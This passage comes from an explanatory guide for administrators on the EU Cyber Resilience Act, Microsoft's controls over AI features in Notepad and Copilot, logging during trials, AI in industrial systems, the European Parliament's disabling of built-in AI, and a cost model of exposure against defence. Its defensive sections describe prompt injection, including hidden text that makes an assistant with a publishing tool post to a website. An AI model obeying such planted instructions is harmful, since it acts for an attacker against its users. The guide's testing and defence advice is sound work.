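The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The deadlines in the first column apply only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw. The Notepad and Excel flaws would not have qualified on the public evidence. A hijacked updater could count as a severe incident, since the law includes events that can introduce malicious code. The law's definition of a vulnerability, "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw", seems broad enough to cover prompt injection. A developer who learns of a real theft carried out through the assistant should therefore prepare a report instead of arguing that the model has no bug.

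Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and keep a list of the software components they use. They must handle flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically by default, with a way to opt out. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from feature updates where technically feasible, so someone using an editor should often be able to get a security fix without also getting a new assistant.

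These dates come from the regulation as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text for amendments before settling their reporting procedure.

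## Deciding what to switch on in an organisation

An administrator often learns about a new feature only after an update has installed it. According to Microsoft's *Manage Notepad*, Notepad's AI features are on by default on managed computers, so every user has them unless the organisation turns them off.

The work goes best in this order: find the affected programs and versions, record which features are on, group users by the data they handle, choose settings, run a trial, watch the logs, and switch off any feature that meets a condition the organisation set beforehand.

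### Finding out what is already on

For each program, the administrator records the version, the Windows edition, the update route and the kind of account people sign in with. The administrator also needs to record whether each new feature (links, web previews, automatic updates, the assistant and its tool calls) is on, off or left to the user. "Left to the user" needs to be a separate entry because a feature that is off during the inventory may be on a week later.

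Menus are a poor guide to which programs include an AI assistant, because the assistant may be renamed, as Notepad's was. It is safer to install each program on a spare computer with the organisation's normal settings, try every feature and note which servers the program contacts.

A policy that turns off an AI feature may not work on older versions of the software. The one for Notepad's AI features needs Notepad 11.2503.16.0 or later. Microsoft had added one of those features, Rewrite, to test versions months earlier, so an older copy may have the assistant, and the policy may not turn it off.

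The Windows edition can also affect which AI features an organisation can turn off. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, reports that Windows 11 26H2 has an AI agent in Settings that people cannot turn off in the most widely used editions. Microsoft's *Policy CSP WindowsAI* lists a switch for AI search in Settings, but not for Windows Pro, and marks it as a preview.

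The administrator then groups users by the most sensitive data they handle and by whether they open files from outside the organisation. Someone who fits two groups, such as an accountant who also writes the annual report, should get the stricter settings or a second computer. A second account on the same computer would not help with Notepad, because its AI policy applies to everyone who uses that computer.

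### Microsoft's controls and what they leave behind

| Control | What it does | What it does not remove |
|---|---|---|
| Notepad AI policy | Blocks the AI features in Notepad | Links, formatting, automatic updates, AI in other programs |
| Copilot removal policy | Uninstalls the Copilot app under three conditions | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot websites, Notepad's AI features |
| AppLocker rule | Stops people installing or opening the Copilot app | The same three |
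| Removal by package name | Uninstalls any preinstalled Store app | Websites, and AI in the programs that remain |
| Copilot block in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | Blocks Copilot in Teams, Outlook, the Microsoft 365 Copilot app and on the work chat website | Copilot in the Edge browser, which has its own policies, and Notepad's AI features |

The Notepad policy, DisableAIFeaturesInNotepad, is easy to misread because enabling it turns the AI features off. They stay on if the policy is disabled or left unset. Administrators can set it through group policy, the Windows registry or Intune, Microsoft's device management service. The policy covers only AI, so a computer with it enabled could still have had the Notepad link flaw.

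The Copilot removal policy has been widely available since 14 April 2026, according to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026). It removes the Copilot app only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also installed, the user did not install the Copilot app themselves, and nobody has opened the app in the last 28 days. It is meant to leave one Copilot app on each computer, so it cannot remove Copilot entirely. It also skips regular users of the app, who are the most likely to paste work into it. Anyone can reinstall the app afterwards.

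For a firmer block, Microsoft recommends AppLocker, a Windows feature that controls which programs people can run. The older "Turn off Windows Copilot" policy will soon be retired, so administrators who rely on it will need a replacement.

A rule written for one Copilot app may not cover another. Microsoft's removal instructions describe the Copilot app as a consumer product that does not accept work accounts. But *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* (2026), an October tutorial on Windows 11 Forum, calls the Copilot app "your AI app for work". The administrator should look up the package name on a test computer before writing the rule.

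The tutorial also covers a setting that stops the app from taking actions automatically, for one account or for all users. The setting may still allow actions that the user approves, so a tester should try approving one. *Enable or Disable Web Browsing in Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) covers a similar setting for browsing inside the app.

Microsoft's *Dynamically remove apps from managed Windows 11 devices* (2026) describes the broadest removal tool, which works on the Enterprise and Education editions. Since it can remove any preinstalled Store app, an administrator should be able to remove the new Notepad and leave people with the older Notepad.exe.

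Blocking addresses at the company firewall is a poor substitute for these settings. Microsoft says it cannot support that approach for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, because the chat is so closely built into other programs that blocking it may break them too. Unpinning the chat removes its button from Outlook and Teams, but Microsoft warns that users can still reach the chat website. A separate policy controls whether Copilot sends web searches to Bing, and administrators can set it for particular groups.

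### Running a trial and watching the logs

Before the trial starts, the organisation should decide what would count as success. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the invented example of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The system's targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and its safety requirements include a limit on network use and few false alarms. An office trial could measure how much time people save on a typical document and how often they have to correct the result.

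A trial should last at least five weeks, so that it includes a monthly Windows update and shows whether the settings survive it. If 20 people each use the assistant on five documents a day for 25 working days and nothing goes wrong, the most likely reason is that none of the 2,500 documents contained an attack. The administrator should therefore add harmless test documents with hidden instructions and check what the program does with them.

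Useful logs record the program's version, the account, the servers contacted, the amount of data sent, and each tool call with the user's answer to any approval request. CISA advises giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of users and machines. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether a person or the assistant deleted a file. Logging the full text of every request would create another store of private documents, so most offices should do that only on test machines.

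Microsoft's usage report for Copilot Chat counts active users and prompts but cannot show what people pasted. If it shows prompts from a group that should have no access, the setting meant to block that group is not working.

The conditions for switching a feature off should be specific enough that the person on duty can act without calling a meeting:

| What happens | What the administrator does |
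|---|---|
| Attackers are using a flaw in the feature and no fix exists | Switch it off for everyone the same day |
| A private test phrase reaches an outside server | Switch off the assistant, and keep the logs |
| The program carries out a forbidden tool call | Switch off all tool calls until the developer explains why |
| An update turns a feature back on | Stop the update for remaining computers, unless it fixes an urgent flaw, and reapply the setting |
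| The provider changes how long it keeps data | Switch off cloud assistance for groups with confidential files until someone reviews the terms |
| Hardly anyone has used the feature in three months | Switch it off, since it adds exposure for little benefit |

The administrator should practise switching the feature off at least once during the trial. This may reveal that the policy takes hours to reach laptops, or that it hides a button while the program keeps contacting the service.

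### Settings for three groups

| | Public writing team | Finance office | Isolated engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | On for web addresses | On for an approved list of sites | Off |
| Updates | Automatic | Automatic, after a day on a few test computers | By hand, from checked media |
| Cloud assistance | On, with work accounts | Off | Off |
| Tool calls | Off | Off | Off |

The writing team produces text for the public, so a leaked draft usually does little harm. The exceptions are embargoed announcements and notes that identify confidential sources, which writers should keep out of the assistant. Writers follow links all day to check facts, and blocking most of them would push people onto their own devices. Tool calls are off because hidden text in a press release could make an assistant with a publishing tool post to the organisation's website. The assistant can still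 draft pages for a person to post.

The finance office handles salary files and bank details alongside invoices from strangers. Adding a cloud assistant would create all the conditions for data theft. The office could also lose money if a false summary gave an attacker's bank account as the supplier's. Switching off tool calls would not prevent that, because a member of staff would make the payment. The office could later try the assistant on documents that its own staff wrote, with web search off and a contract that covers data retention. It needs updates quickly because it opens spreadsheets from outside, but testing them for one day first reduces the risk that a bad update stops the payroll.

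The engineering workstation is offline, so web links can't open, but a link to a local file might still start a program. A plain editor without clickable links avoids this risk. A cloud assistant probably won't work there either, but switching it off still matters because someone may later connect the machine to a network for a repair. A local model would not need a connection, but engineers would still have to check its answers before relying on them.

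### Industrial systems

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, generators and traffic signals. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on using AI in these systems. Its version history lists no later revision. The guidance is voluntary and offers principles and an invented example rather than test results.

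The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. A model may produce a plausible but false reading, and an operator who believes it could damage equipment or hurt someone. The agencies describe mainly predictive models near the equipment, each doing one job, such as spotting unusual vibration. They place language models in the business network, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

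For AI that does influence equipment, the agencies want people to be involved in decisions, and they want thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection, so buyers should ask whether the device works without one. The contract should let the operator switch off the AI features.

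#### One-way data transfer

The guidance prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. An ordinary network connection still carries replies to the sender. A data diode is hardware that makes replies impossible, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A transfer could work like this:

1. A server in the plant collects readings and removes anything the analysis does not need.
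2. A staging computer logs each file and sends it through the diode.
3. The AI system analyses the files on the business network.
4. An engineer reads the result and decides whether to change anything in the plant.

The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it numbers the files, adds a checksum to each to let the receiver detect damage, and sends everything more than once. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, sending two copies reduces the chance of losing a file to 1 in 10,000.

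A diode that points outwards blocks attacks through that link but does not protect the exported data. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment lists stay valuable to attackers for a long time, so they should not be exported. An engineer can also carry errors or injected instructions back in by copying the AI's recommendation into a controller, so the recommendation needs the same checks as advice from a stranger.

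#### Offline updates

An isolated computer cannot fetch its own fixes, so someone has to carry them in:

1. On a connected computer, download the update and check the publisher's signature and the version number.
2. Read the release notes for new features, because a security update may also bring an assistant.
3. Scan the file and copy it to a drive that has no other use.
4. Install it on a test machine inside the isolated network, and check that features which were off are still off.
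5. Install it on the remaining machines and record the new version.

Installing updates from a drive takes longer than updating automatically, and attackers can also get in through the drive. The delay is acceptable for a flaw that an attacker can reach only over the internet, but riskier for one triggered by opening a file, because engineers bring in drawings and project files the same way.

### The European Parliament's refusal

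In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of its members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries among the disabled features. The Parliament left email, calendars and other everyday programs on.

The Parliament said it was concerned about data leaving the device. *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, a Politico report, quotes an internal email saying that some features used cloud services for tasks the device could handle itself. The technical staff were still working out how much data the providers received, and until they knew, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled".

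The European Parliament handles draft laws and confidential letters, so switching off the AI features was sensible. Staff lost some convenience, and the Parliament can reverse the decision. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* calls the measure temporary. But the email did not set a date for turning the features back on or say what evidence would be enough to do so, so the ban could last indefinitely.

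Other organisations cannot copy the Parliament's settings, because it would not name the features or operating systems affected. Press accounts differ on which devices the ban covers. The Next Web mentions tablets and smartphones, while Computing includes laptops. The ban does not cover personal phones, which staff may use for the tools they have lost. The Parliament advised members to check the AI settings on their own devices and to keep work emails and documents away from AI tools that scan content.

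### Comparing less exposure with more defence

The Parliament reduced its exposure instead of adding defences around the features. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, offers a model that can compare the two approaches. The chance of compromise is

p = α / (α + d)

where α is exposure, meaning how widely a firm deploys AI, and d is its investment in defence. With α = 4, raising d from 1 to 2 lowers the chance from 80% to 67%. Raising d to 3 lowers it only to 57%, so each extra unit of defence helps less than the one before.

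Halving exposure while keeping d at 1 also gives 67%. But Choi assumes that the damage from a compromise grows in proportion to α as well, which makes the expected loss proportional to α²/(α + d):

| Exposure α | Defence d | Chance of compromise | Relative expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 3.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 1.33 |

In the model, halving exposure leaves half as much expected loss as doubling defence does. A firm that halves its exposure also gives up whatever the features it leaves off would have earned, which the model counts separately.

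The model covers only the extra risk that AI brings. With no defence, p is 100%, meaning that the AI-related exposure is completely unprotected, not that a breach is certain. Choi assumes that a firm gives more capable AI wider access to data and systems because its controls have not kept up. The firm chooses α and d together to maximise its expected profit.

Under these assumptions, better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. In Choi's healthcare example, where breaches are expensive, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to 1.68 at a capability of 5. In the retail example, it rises throughout. The best level does not fall in either case if the AI's access stays the same as capability increases. An administrator who moves to a stronger model should therefore keep its permissions unchanged until there is a reason to extend them.

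None of these percentages is a forecast for one firm. α and d have no units, so nobody can say whether an assistant in Notepad adds 4 to a firm's exposure or 0.4. Choi scales the losses from average breach costs by industry, and describes the results as illustrations, not estimates. The formula also treats all exposure alike, regardless of what the assistant's tools can do.

The assumption that access grows with capability is plausible but untested. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. This shows that excess access is common, but Choi acknowledges that it does not show access growing with capability, and says no existing dataset measures this.
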